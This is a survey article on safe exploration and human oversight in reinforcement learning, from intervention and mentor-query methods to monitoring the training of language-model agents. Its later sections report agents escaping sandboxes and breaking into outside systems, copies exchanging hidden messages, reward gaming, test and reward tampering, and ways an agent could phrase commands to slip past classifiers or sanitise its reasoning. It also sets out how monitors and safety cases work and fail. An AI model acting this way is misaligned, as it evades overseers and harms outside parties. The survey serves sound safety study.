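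Kelly and colleagues tested the trained policies on a real car with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while a policy trained only on normal driving had one collision and left the road six times. These counts exclude anything that went wrong during training. The published rates imply that the tests of the DAgger and normal-driving policies covered only about a kilometre each, and Kelly and colleagues caution that there were too few data for firm conclusions. They also say the method is unsuitable where a person cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

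*RLIF* (2023) treats the person's decision to intervene as a reward signal. The agent receives a negative reward when the person takes over, so it learns to avoid behavior that prompts an intervention. The person still has to watch for trouble but doesn't have to be very good at getting out of it, and nobody has to write a reward function. The paper leaves the safety of this kind of supervised exploration to future research.

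*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a system for training real robot arms. An operator takes over when the robot needs help, and the system adds these corrections to both the original demonstrations and the robot's own experience. The robot learns from both sets of data and from a reward for completing the task, so it can improve on the operator's technique.

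HIL-SERL takes a lot of the operator's time. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, ran it on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. The operator controlled the arm for 54 per cent of the training steps, and the trained robots succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts. *ReF-HIL* (2026), another recent method for robot arms, also starts each task with 20 successful human demonstrations, and a person then corrects the robot. Neither evaluation was designed to count catastrophic mistakes, and success rates don't measure them, because a robot can fail to fold a towel without doing any harm or hit something before it succeeds.

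### Letting programs do most of the intervening

Lin and colleagues' own system, published in October 2026, hands most corrections to other programs. At regular points, a learned scheduler gives control of the arm to one of three controllers:

- the policy that the robot is learning
- a program that steers the arm back to the path of a successful demonstration
- a scripted plan that locates the objects and then moves and grips in a set order

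The scheduler's reward is the task reward minus a small penalty for using either form of help, which encourages it to hand control back as the policy improves. A helper that works well could leave the policy with no chance to practise, so the system periodically makes the scheduler let the policy act alone, and it lengthens these periods when the policy does well. In a task where the arm transfers a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent during training.

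On average across the five tasks, people controlled the arm for only 0.77 per cent of the steps, and the trained robots succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts. People and programs together still controlled 56 per cent of the steps, about the same as the operator's share in HIL-SERL.

The saving in human attention is smaller than it appears from these percentages. Training on the ring task took 131 minutes, and a person controlled the arm for only about 24 seconds of that time. But Lin and colleagues kept human takeover as a safety measure, so someone had to be ready to step in throughout. Most takeovers came early in training, when the policy was most likely to act unsafely.

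The scripted plan also requires somebody to know in advance how to do the task. When Lin and colleagues removed the plan, the robots never succeeded at either task tested. The plan had therefore replaced some of the operator's work with programming. Lin and colleagues report task success and human control but don't count unsafe events, so it is unclear whether the robots made fewer dangerous mistakes than with a person correcting them.

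### Asking people to judge imagined behaviour

A person can also judge dangerous behaviour that never takes place. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method called ReQueST, in which the agent learns about danger from invented examples before it starts the task:

1. A program learns a model of the environment from recorded behaviour.
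2. It uses the model to generate imaginary sequences of states and actions.
3. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. A group of neural networks, called the reward model, learns to predict these labels. The program then generates new sequences, until the person is satisfied with the predictions.
5. The agent starts work, using both models to plan its actions.

Random sequences of behaviour would waste much of the person's time, so the program generates four kinds that are likely to be informative: those for which the networks' predictions differ, those with very high predicted reward, those with very low predicted reward, and those unlike anything already labelled. Sequences with high predicted reward are especially useful because they can reveal a mistake in the reward model that the agent would otherwise exploit.

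Each sequence τ comes from solving

$$\max_\tau \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where J(τ) measures how informative the sequence is in one of these four ways, p(τ) is how likely the sequence is according to the model, and λ sets the balance between the two. If λ is too low, the sequence may make no sense to the person, but if it is too high, the program may never show anything unusual. The best balance depended on the task. In a car-racing game, realistic sequences worked best, while in a simple navigation task the program had to be free to show places that the agent could not easily reach.

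In the navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. The reward model learned to recognise all the unsafe states, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents whose reward models had learned only from real behaviour entered it 75 per cent of the time, because they had rarely been near it in training.

Reddy and colleagues used a program in place of the person, so these experiments took no human time. They also trained the model of the environment on random exploration, which could cause accidents in a real building. They point out that one model can serve many tasks, so the exploration would not have to be repeated for each one, and that recordings of safe behaviour could replace it.

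Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena without falling off the edge, seeing only the view from its own position. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena while trying to avoid the edge, and the model was trained on the recordings. In two more batches of work, totalling 10 hours, contractors judged short imaginary videos by drawing a curve for each one to show how good or bad each moment was.

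This took 170 hours of human time, far more than the 4.5 hours of oversight in the Atari experiments. But the work was much easier to divide among people, and nobody had to react in time to prevent an accident. A contractor could spend about 90 seconds on a 50-step video clip. When Rahtz and colleagues used less data, performance declined gradually, and about 250 of the 700 curves gave most of the benefit.

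Even in the best case, an ordinary learning agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and contractors caused all the remaining falls while exploring. Rahtz and colleagues had not tried very hard to prevent these falls, and they expect that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. The agent didn't need to see anyone fall to learn to avoid the edge. When they discarded all recordings that contained an accident and repeated the process, the finished agent was about as safe as before.

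The finished agent made very few mistakes, but it collected only two apples on average, while the ordinary agent collected all three. Planning was also slow, taking about 15 minutes to compute an episode that lasts about 15 seconds in the game, even with 50 machines. A real robot would need a much faster version.

In a second test, the arena contained two blocks, and the distance between them determined the ordinary agent's reward. Touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The ordinary agent pushed them apart, which gave it a high reward for the rest of the episode, and it barely collected any apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, because its reward came from human judgments. It still touched the blocks sometimes, mostly in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

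Rahtz and colleagues also describe tasks for which the method may not work. In helicopter flight, for example, only a few experts could explore safely. The method also relies partly on nearly unsafe situations, like standing close to an edge, to teach the agent where danger begins. A robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor gets no such warning, since the cup is safe until the robot lets go. Practising with plastic cups might help if the model can apply what it learns to porcelain.

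All these methods require people to recognise danger. Rahtz and colleagues consider this reasonable for present tasks, but warn that a future AI system might tamper with its own reward in ways that people can't detect.

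## Letting the agent ask for help

A mentor is an overseer who acts or advises only when the agent asks. This takes much less of a person's time than watching every action, but the agent has to recognize when it needs help and ask before it makes a mistake. Many algorithms, including García and Fernández's PI-SRL, have the agent ask for help when it is uncertain, but few come with a proof of how well the agent will do when some mistakes are permanent.

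### Why ordinary learning guarantees fail

Researchers often measure learning by regret, which is the total reward the best policy would have earned minus what the agent earned. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. For example, a regret of √T is 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, so the average loss per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

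One permanent mistake can rule this out. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of an agent that earns 1 point per step as long as it chooses action a. If it ever chooses b, it enters what Kosoy calls a trap, a state where it earns nothing forever. In a second environment, a and b are swapped. Like the robot in the two buildings, the agent can't tell which environment it is in without risking the trap, so every algorithm has regret proportional to T in at least one of them.

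Most theorems avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that the agent can always recover, or that someone resets it after each episode, so an algorithm can try everything. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Why an agent that tries everything meets a trap

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even a much weaker guarantee, asymptotic optimality, is dangerous. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually matches the best available from its current position. This standard ignores past mistakes. An agent in a trap meets it, because no other policy would do better there.

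Suppose the agent has gone down a corridor ten times and decides never to do so again. There is a possible environment that would have looked the same so far, but in which the eleventh visit brings the maximum reward forever. An agent that is optimal in every environment must therefore make the eleventh visit. The same argument applies to every later visit, so the agent has to carry out every plan infinitely often in every kind of situation that keeps recurring.

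If one of those plans has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most 0.999ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if it loses the opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom to act before it became unable to destroy itself. The theorem also assumes that the environment doesn't offer near-maximum reward forever, since an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring.

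*Inq*, an agent from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), has this kind of guarantee. It explores more when it expects to learn more, so the theorem applies to it. The theorem covers an endless run and doesn't specify when it will end in an accident, so the accident could be very far off.

An agent that weighs risk against reward may stop exploring. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, the agent can get half a point per step for certain, or try an action that may give a full point from some unknown step onwards. The action is worth trying once early on. After a failed attempt at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a point is below 1 per cent, so the agent does better to leave it alone. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent may then miss a reward, and propose the more modest goal of doing at least as well as a mentor.

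### Maximising the chance of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make avoiding catastrophe the agent's only goal. In each round, the agent receives an input $x_t$, such as a medical scan, and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, provided that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all T rounds is the product of the payoffs:

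$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in every round has a near-perfect average, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To raise that chance to 99 per cent, it would need a payoff of about 0.99999 in each round.

Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both this difference and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It can learn only from the mentor's answers.

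To use an answer more than once, the agent has to apply it to similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume that this is possible and call the assumption local generalization:

$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and L is a constant. If the agent faces input x and copies what the mentor did for x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′. For example, if L is 0.1 and the distance is 0.02, the change is at most 0.002.

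### Why occasional questions can fail

Even with local generalization, an agent that asks for help only occasionally can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that its mentor would be certain to avoid. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that asks a sublinear number of questions, the worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows.

The proof uses inputs drawn at random between 0 and 1, and two possible actions. It divides the range into equal sections. Each section has its own correct action, which could be either of the two, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. The wrong action is most dangerous in the middle of a section and harmless at the edges, so the risk changes gradually enough to satisfy local generalization.

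Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the agent has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and guesses wrongly in about 450,000. A wrong guess has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, which gives

$$e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000} = e^{-11.25} \approx \frac{1}{77{,}000}$$

as the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe, although no single guess had a risk above 1 in 20,000.

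The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. The agent could ask about every section if there were 500. If there were a million, each would be so narrow that the agent could guess wrong in every round and still have at least a 61 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

### When occasional questions are enough

The mentor in that proof follows no pattern across sections. The agent can do much better if it knows the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn.

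One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which every combination of answers is given by some policy in the class. For example, suppose the class contains all rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than a certain distance". At any single distance, some rules brake and others don't. But given two different distances, no rule brakes at the larger one and carries on at the smaller one, so the VC dimension is 1.

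Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both approach zero if the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are not too concentrated on particular points. If an opponent can choose every input, the theorem instead requires a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension. The braking rules don't meet this condition when distance can take any value.

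The algorithm starts with a list of candidate policies that approximates the whole class. In each round, it does the following:

1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have answered differently.
2. It picks a candidate, favouring those that have agreed with the mentor most often.
3. It looks for the most similar past input for which the mentor's answer was the action this candidate proposes.
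4. If that input is too different from the present one, it asks the mentor. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

Suppose the mentor has carried on driving at 3 metres from an obstacle. If the chosen candidate would carry on at 2.9 metres, the agent may do so. If it would carry on at 1 metre, the agent asks for help, because no similar answer from the mentor supports carrying on. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the danger of each one.

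Designers set a stricter similarity limit for a longer planned run, so the total risk approaches zero as the planned length increases, but within a single run the risk adds up from round to round. The list of candidate policies can also be enormous. The paper's bound on its length is about 70 quadrillion for a million rounds, inputs described by one number and a VC dimension of 3.

### Earning reward when mistakes are permanent

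The 2024 paper compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, so it doesn't account for the agent ending up in worse situations. It leaves open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in an environment with irreversible actions and no resets. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show that it can, under similar assumptions, even with infinitely many states.

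Regret here is the reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state minus the reward the agent earned. Suppose the mentor would reach a state worth 1 point per step, but the agent falls into a trap worth 0. The agent's regret then grows by 1 point at every remaining step. If the agent has a 10 per cent chance of falling in at the start, its expected regret over T steps is about 10 per cent of T, so sublinear regret requires that chance to approach zero as T grows. A fall just before the end adds little regret, so a separate limit on the risk of catastrophe still matters.

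The proof has three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one learning problem into a solution to a harder one:

- **From constant to occasional feedback.** An algorithm that normally sees the right answer in every round can learn from k random questions instead. Its bound on mistakes then grows by a factor of T/k.
- **From few mistakes to few catastrophes.** Adding the similarity check makes the remaining mistakes less dangerous.
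- **From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** Any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in all the environments covered by the earlier result also earns nearly as much as the mentor, without any change to the algorithm.

For the last reduction, Plaut and colleagues split the regret into the part that comes from being in worse states than the mentor would be in and the part that comes from choosing worse actions in those states. Both parts stay small if the agent rarely departs from the mentor's behaviour in a way that matters.

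The bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow in proportion to

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

where n is the number of quantities that describe a state. This is sublinear, but only barely when n is large. The table gives the resulting share of steps with a question, leaving out constants and other factors.

| Quantities describing a state | Share of steps with a question in a run of a million | Length of run needed to reduce the share to 1% |
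|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 100 million steps |
| 2 | 10% | 1 trillion steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting with recorded data, so that the agent doesn't have to ask for help across the whole range of states.

### Asking when several explanations remain possible

An agent can also decide when to ask by keeping a list of possible environments and updating the probability of each as it learns. This approach doesn't need a measure of similarity, but it does need the true environment to be on the list.

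In Kosoy's method, delegative reinforcement learning, each hypothesis describes a possible environment and how the mentor would behave in it. The mentor must never enter a trap, and must have at least some minimum chance of taking the best long-term action in every state. The agent may take an action itself only if the mentor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. Otherwise, it lets the mentor act.

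This solves the problem of the two buildings. The robot knows that either a staircase or a charging dock lies to the east, so it asks the mentor at the last square. Suppose the mentor goes east 10 per cent of the time if the dock is there, and never if the staircase is. A single move east then proves that the dock is there. If the robot started with even odds, 44 answers without a move east reduce the probability of the dock to below 1 per cent, and the robot can stop considering that possibility.

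Kosoy proves that the agent's regret, measured against the best possible policy, grows more slowly than its planning horizon, so the agent can do better than its mentor. The number of questions grows as the fourth root of the horizon, and regret grows as its three-quarter power. For a horizon of about 100 million steps, these powers are about 100 and 1 million (1 per cent of the horizon), leaving out factors that grow with the number of explanations. The proof requires finitely many explanations, states and actions.

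Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of possible environments. Their agent considers the most probable ones, taking just enough to account for a chosen share β of its belief, such as 95 per cent. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those environments. The agent asks the mentor for help when every action has a worst-case value of zero, or when the mentor seems likely to earn more than the chosen policy's worst case by at least a random margin.

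Suppose neither the robot nor its mentor has ever gone over the edge of the landing. One environment on the list matches everything the robot has seen, but gives zero reward forever after anyone goes over. If β is high enough to include that environment, going over the edge has a worst-case value of zero, so the robot chooses something else or asks the mentor, even though nobody told it about the stairs.

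Cohen and Hutter use this argument to prove that the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The chance that it does so is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w}$$

where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the environment in which that event ends all reward. If w is one in a million and designers accept a 1 per cent risk, β must be at least 99.999999 per cent. They can't calculate w for a disaster they haven't thought of, so choosing β involves some guesswork.

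The agent also avoids unprecedented events that would be beneficial. Once the mentor has caused an event, the theorem no longer applies to it, so the agent may repeat it. The agent can still outperform the mentor by taking the mentor's better actions more often than the mentor does. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 point and one worth half a point, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

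| Method | When the agent asks | What the proof guarantees | What it assumes about the mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | An action might be unsafe under some remaining explanation | Close to the best possible reward, with few questions | Never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action |
| Cohen and Hutter | The mentor might do much better than the agent's worst case, or every action could be disastrous | Eventually at least the mentor's reward, and probably no unprecedented event caused by the agent | Its policy is on the agent's list; it must avoid the catastrophe itself |
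| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | At random, and in unfamiliar states | Average reward approaches the mentor's | Follows a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn |

### A test in a grid with traps

Kosoy, Cohen and Hutter, and Plaut and colleagues support these methods with theorems only. Cohen and colleagues tested a related agent, Mentee, which is more likely to ask the mentor for help when it expects to learn more by doing so. Mentee had to find reward dispensers on a 10-by-10 grid. Each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap, which would take 30 points from the agent at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random.

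Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three agents that explored on their own, including Inq. Those three kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on about 6.7 per cent of steps.

The test shows that an agent can learn a good policy from a mentor who is safe but not skilled. It doesn't show how Mentee would perform with a mentor who makes mistakes. Mentee's guarantee is also limited to exploration, because the mentor does all the exploring. When Mentee acts on its own to earn reward, it can still enter a trap it has wrongly judged safe.

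### How far the agent can rely on its mentor

An agent that matches an unsafe mentor is also unsafe. If a mentor has a 0.999 chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round, the mentor and a perfect copy each have a 37 per cent chance of avoiding it in all 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to avoid the application.

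A mentor only has to act as they normally would, while a person who blocks the agent's actions has to recognise which ones are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues note that people may never take a dangerous sequence of actions themselves because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to see the danger when an agent proposes it. Cohen and colleagues prefer blocking if people can reliably recognise risky actions, because it interferes less with the agent.

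Real people also answer inconsistently, especially when they are tired. Plaut and colleagues' algorithms assume the mentor always gives the same answer to the same input, but in Cohen and Hutter's model, the mentor's choices can depend on chance and on everything that has happened so far.

All these theorems assume that the environment does not change until the answer arrives. If a robot makes 20 decisions a second and asks for help on 3.2 per cent of them, it asks roughly every 1.6 seconds. A person could not keep up, and the robot would go on moving while it waited unless it had a safe way to stop. Even an immediate answer would be useless if the robot were already sliding towards the stairs and could not stop.

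### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

The similarity check works only if situations that look alike to the agent carry similar risks. The staircase breaks this assumption, just as it ruled out a useful slope bound, so the robot has to ask on each square, which is practical with only 100 squares. If the robot relies on a camera, two squares may look almost the same, and the check may let it copy the wrong answer.

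Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the agent would need a distance measure that treated these two spots as very different. The agent doesn't need to know L or how the measure represents each case, but it must be able to calculate the exact distance to the nearest relevant case. Plaut and colleagues compare this ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built.

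Evidence suggests that current AI agents often fail to notice risk. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 2,518 runs on long tasks, including software engineering and computer use. Of the unsafe actions it identified, 75 per cent were irreversible, and the agents took 97 per cent without acknowledging any risk. An agent that asked for help only when it acknowledged a risk would have asked about very few of them.

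Noticing a mistake afterwards made little difference to whether agents recovered from it. In software engineering, agents recovered from their first mistake in 76 per cent of cases whether they noticed it or not. In computer use, they recovered in 18 per cent of cases when they noticed it and 16 per cent when they didn't. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an unchecked assumption early in a task can affect every later step, and that an early irreversible action limits which corrections are possible later. An agent may therefore need to ask for help when it makes the assumption, well before it proposes an action that looks dangerous.

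## Overseeing the training of language-model agents

An agent that doesn't recognise a risky action won't ask for help with it, so companies that train language models to use computers have to watch for such actions themselves. During training, the model receives a task, such as repairing a program, and writes a command. Other software runs the command and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. When the model finishes, a grader (a program or another model) scores the work, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to contain their effects.

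### What changes when the agent uses a computer

Unlike the staircase robot, which has four possible actions, an agent that can run code can write any program, so nobody can list its dangerous actions in advance. A command that is harmless alone may also do damage when it follows another.

Companies also train many copies of an agent at once. If 10,000 copies each ran one command every ten seconds, checking every command would require 800 people working around the clock, even at the 0.8 seconds per decision that the overseers needed in Pong. Judging a program takes much longer than judging the position of a paddle.

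Agents are also being given longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered, so the company paused access until it had added new tests and a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions.

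Language-model agents can sometimes reach real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These were tests of finished or partly trained models, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces some of the behaviour to training. In one training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this. Copies that should have worked separately had also found ways to exchange messages. An internal team noticed some of these messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant these findings were.

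The tasks made the incident worse. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An agent that earns reward only for a solution has no reason to stop when it can't find one, so OpenAI now also rewards agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

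### OpenAI's monitoring system

In July, OpenAI monitored many of the training runs for its most capable models, but not the evaluations in which the incident took place. It later ran its current monitors on the records and found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the same investigation, so the test may overstate how early the monitors would catch a different kind of incident.

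OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a wider system with several stages:

1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the word or part of a word that it produces at each step.
2. If they find something suspicious, they pass it to automated investigators, which use more computation at each further stage. The investigators examine the agent's actions, its available written reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.
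3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to its attention.
4. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and otherwise they should pause the activity.

The last step requires a justification for letting the run continue, which is sensible when responders can't tell what an agent is doing. But the two periods add up, so an agent could keep running for an hour even if responders meet every target.

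Monitoring in several stages saves computation. If an investigation takes 100 times as much computation as the activity it examines, investigating everything would multiply the total by about 100, but investigating one part in a thousand adds only 10 per cent. OpenAI estimates that in practice monitoring takes about 20 per cent of the computation used to generate the monitored output, with large differences between tasks.

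OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more capable Astra, the requirement covers any use of tools. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

### Blocking an action or detecting it afterwards

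A monitor that raises an alert half an hour after an action cannot prevent that action. Whether this matters depends on whether the harm can be undone. The company can replace a sandbox if an agent deletes every file in it, but if the agent has sent a password to an outside server, stopping the run won't undo the leak.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a classifier that acts earlier, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It was a response to three incidents Anthropic reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems because someone had left internet access open in an outside company's test environment. When the classifier detects an agent probing aggressively, trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Like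 the learned blockers in the Atari experiments, it has not been proven to catch everything.

A blocker has to allow or stop each action quickly, without seeing what the agent will do next. Suppose an agent copies a password file into its working folder and, twenty commands later, uploads the folder to another computer. The copy might be part of a legitimate task, so the blocker may have to allow it and stop the upload instead. A monitor that reviews the whole sequence afterwards can detect the theft more easily, but by then the upload has happened. A company that uses both can block obvious dangers immediately and use the slower monitor for cases that are harder to judge.

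OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system of the slower kind for models that customers use. It reviews the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working, and can stop a conversation. OpenAI warns customers that the system may miss problems or flag legitimate activity.

During training, an agent can learn to exploit a blocker's errors, as happened in Road Runner. A language model might similarly learn to phrase a forbidden command so that the classifier doesn't recognise it. Anthropic says it modified its classifier for training environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, but doesn't explain how.

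The same concern applies to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. Monitors are more useful if this reasoning is candid, but a model may learn to write harmless-sounding reasoning while behaving as before if a grader rewards it. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the chain of thought from automated graders, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. It is easy to train on the chain of thought by mistake, and Anthropic found that it had done so in some runs because of several configuration errors.

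### The training incident of 20 September 2026

A month after OpenAI announced its new monitoring, an agent in a training run reached the internet through a gap in the restrictions. It was supposed to find information without live internet access.

According to Vesti.bg's *OpenAI спря обучението на AI след като модел "избяга"*, a Bulgarian report that credits the technology site TechSpot, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and an employee began to look at the alert three minutes later. An automatic mechanism should have stopped the run but failed, and training continued for another two and a half hours until someone ended it by hand.

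Detection was therefore faster than OpenAI's 30-minute target, and the review began almost immediately. The delay came between the alert and the stop. In two and a half hours, 10,000 copies that each run a command every ten seconds can run nine million commands.

The reward already penalised what the agent did. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the penalty had worked correctly but still decided not to resume training that model. As with the staircase robot, the penalty came after the attempt, too late to prevent it.

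OpenAI's safety case, its argument for why the run was safe, "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption was true. The safety case could not protect against internet access because it had ruled that out, just as a shield cannot protect against a hazard missing from its model.

The company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the system further. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) treats the incident as evidence that the August measures were insufficient. That is fair for the network restrictions and the automatic stop, but the monitors, also part of those measures, did detect the agent. According to Vesti.bg, OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent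 levels, either of which should have kept the agent off the internet.

### Repairing the tasks that reward bad behaviour

Monitoring catches an agent that is already misbehaving. Anthropic has also tried to prevent misbehavior by removing the rewards that encourage it. Each training environment combines a task, the tools for doing it and a grader, and a badly designed environment can give a high score for cheating. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might earn full marks by changing the test that was supposed to check the repair.

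Three episodes in 2026 show how much work it takes to oversee training. In February, Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model was gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats. The model was also addressing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier version of the model and changed the training environments.

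In April, it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as cheating, broken tasks or wrong settings, and readmitted them only after repairs. Some human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

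After the July incidents, Anthropic paused training its unreleased models in higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks while it built the blocking classifier for training. By 31 August, most of this training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed human review and others needed a newer version of the classifier.

Anthropic also ran an experiment without such checks. It trained a model on 80 real environments where it knew an agent could cheat, then tested the model in simulations where another language model made up the results of every command. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems belonging to other companies. It would also tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

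The experiment is evidence that rewarding cheating can make an agent more dangerous in other situations. It doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary training, where a much smaller share of the environments can be cheated. Anthropic cautions that cheating is not the only cause of such behaviour, even in its own incidents.

### Safety cases before a training run

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where accidents can kill people. A language-model agent can do harm before deployment, so OpenAI wants to apply safety cases to training.

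OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September incident, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI aspires to full safety cases, but acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

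The documents would cover three kinds of safeguard: training that discourages dangerous behaviour, sandboxes that contain it, and monitors that detect it. The Chinese journalist Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out how the company would use them:

- The training team writes the safety case. Somebody from another team then writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond.
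- Senior leaders review both documents. They include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
- If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company pauses every run that relies on it.
- Auditors get enough access to check that the claims are true.

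The automatic pause only partly addresses what went wrong on 20 September, when a person acknowledged the alert after three minutes but the stopping mechanism failed. A safety case for a similar run would therefore need evidence that the mechanism works, for example from regular drills in which staff trigger it without warning.

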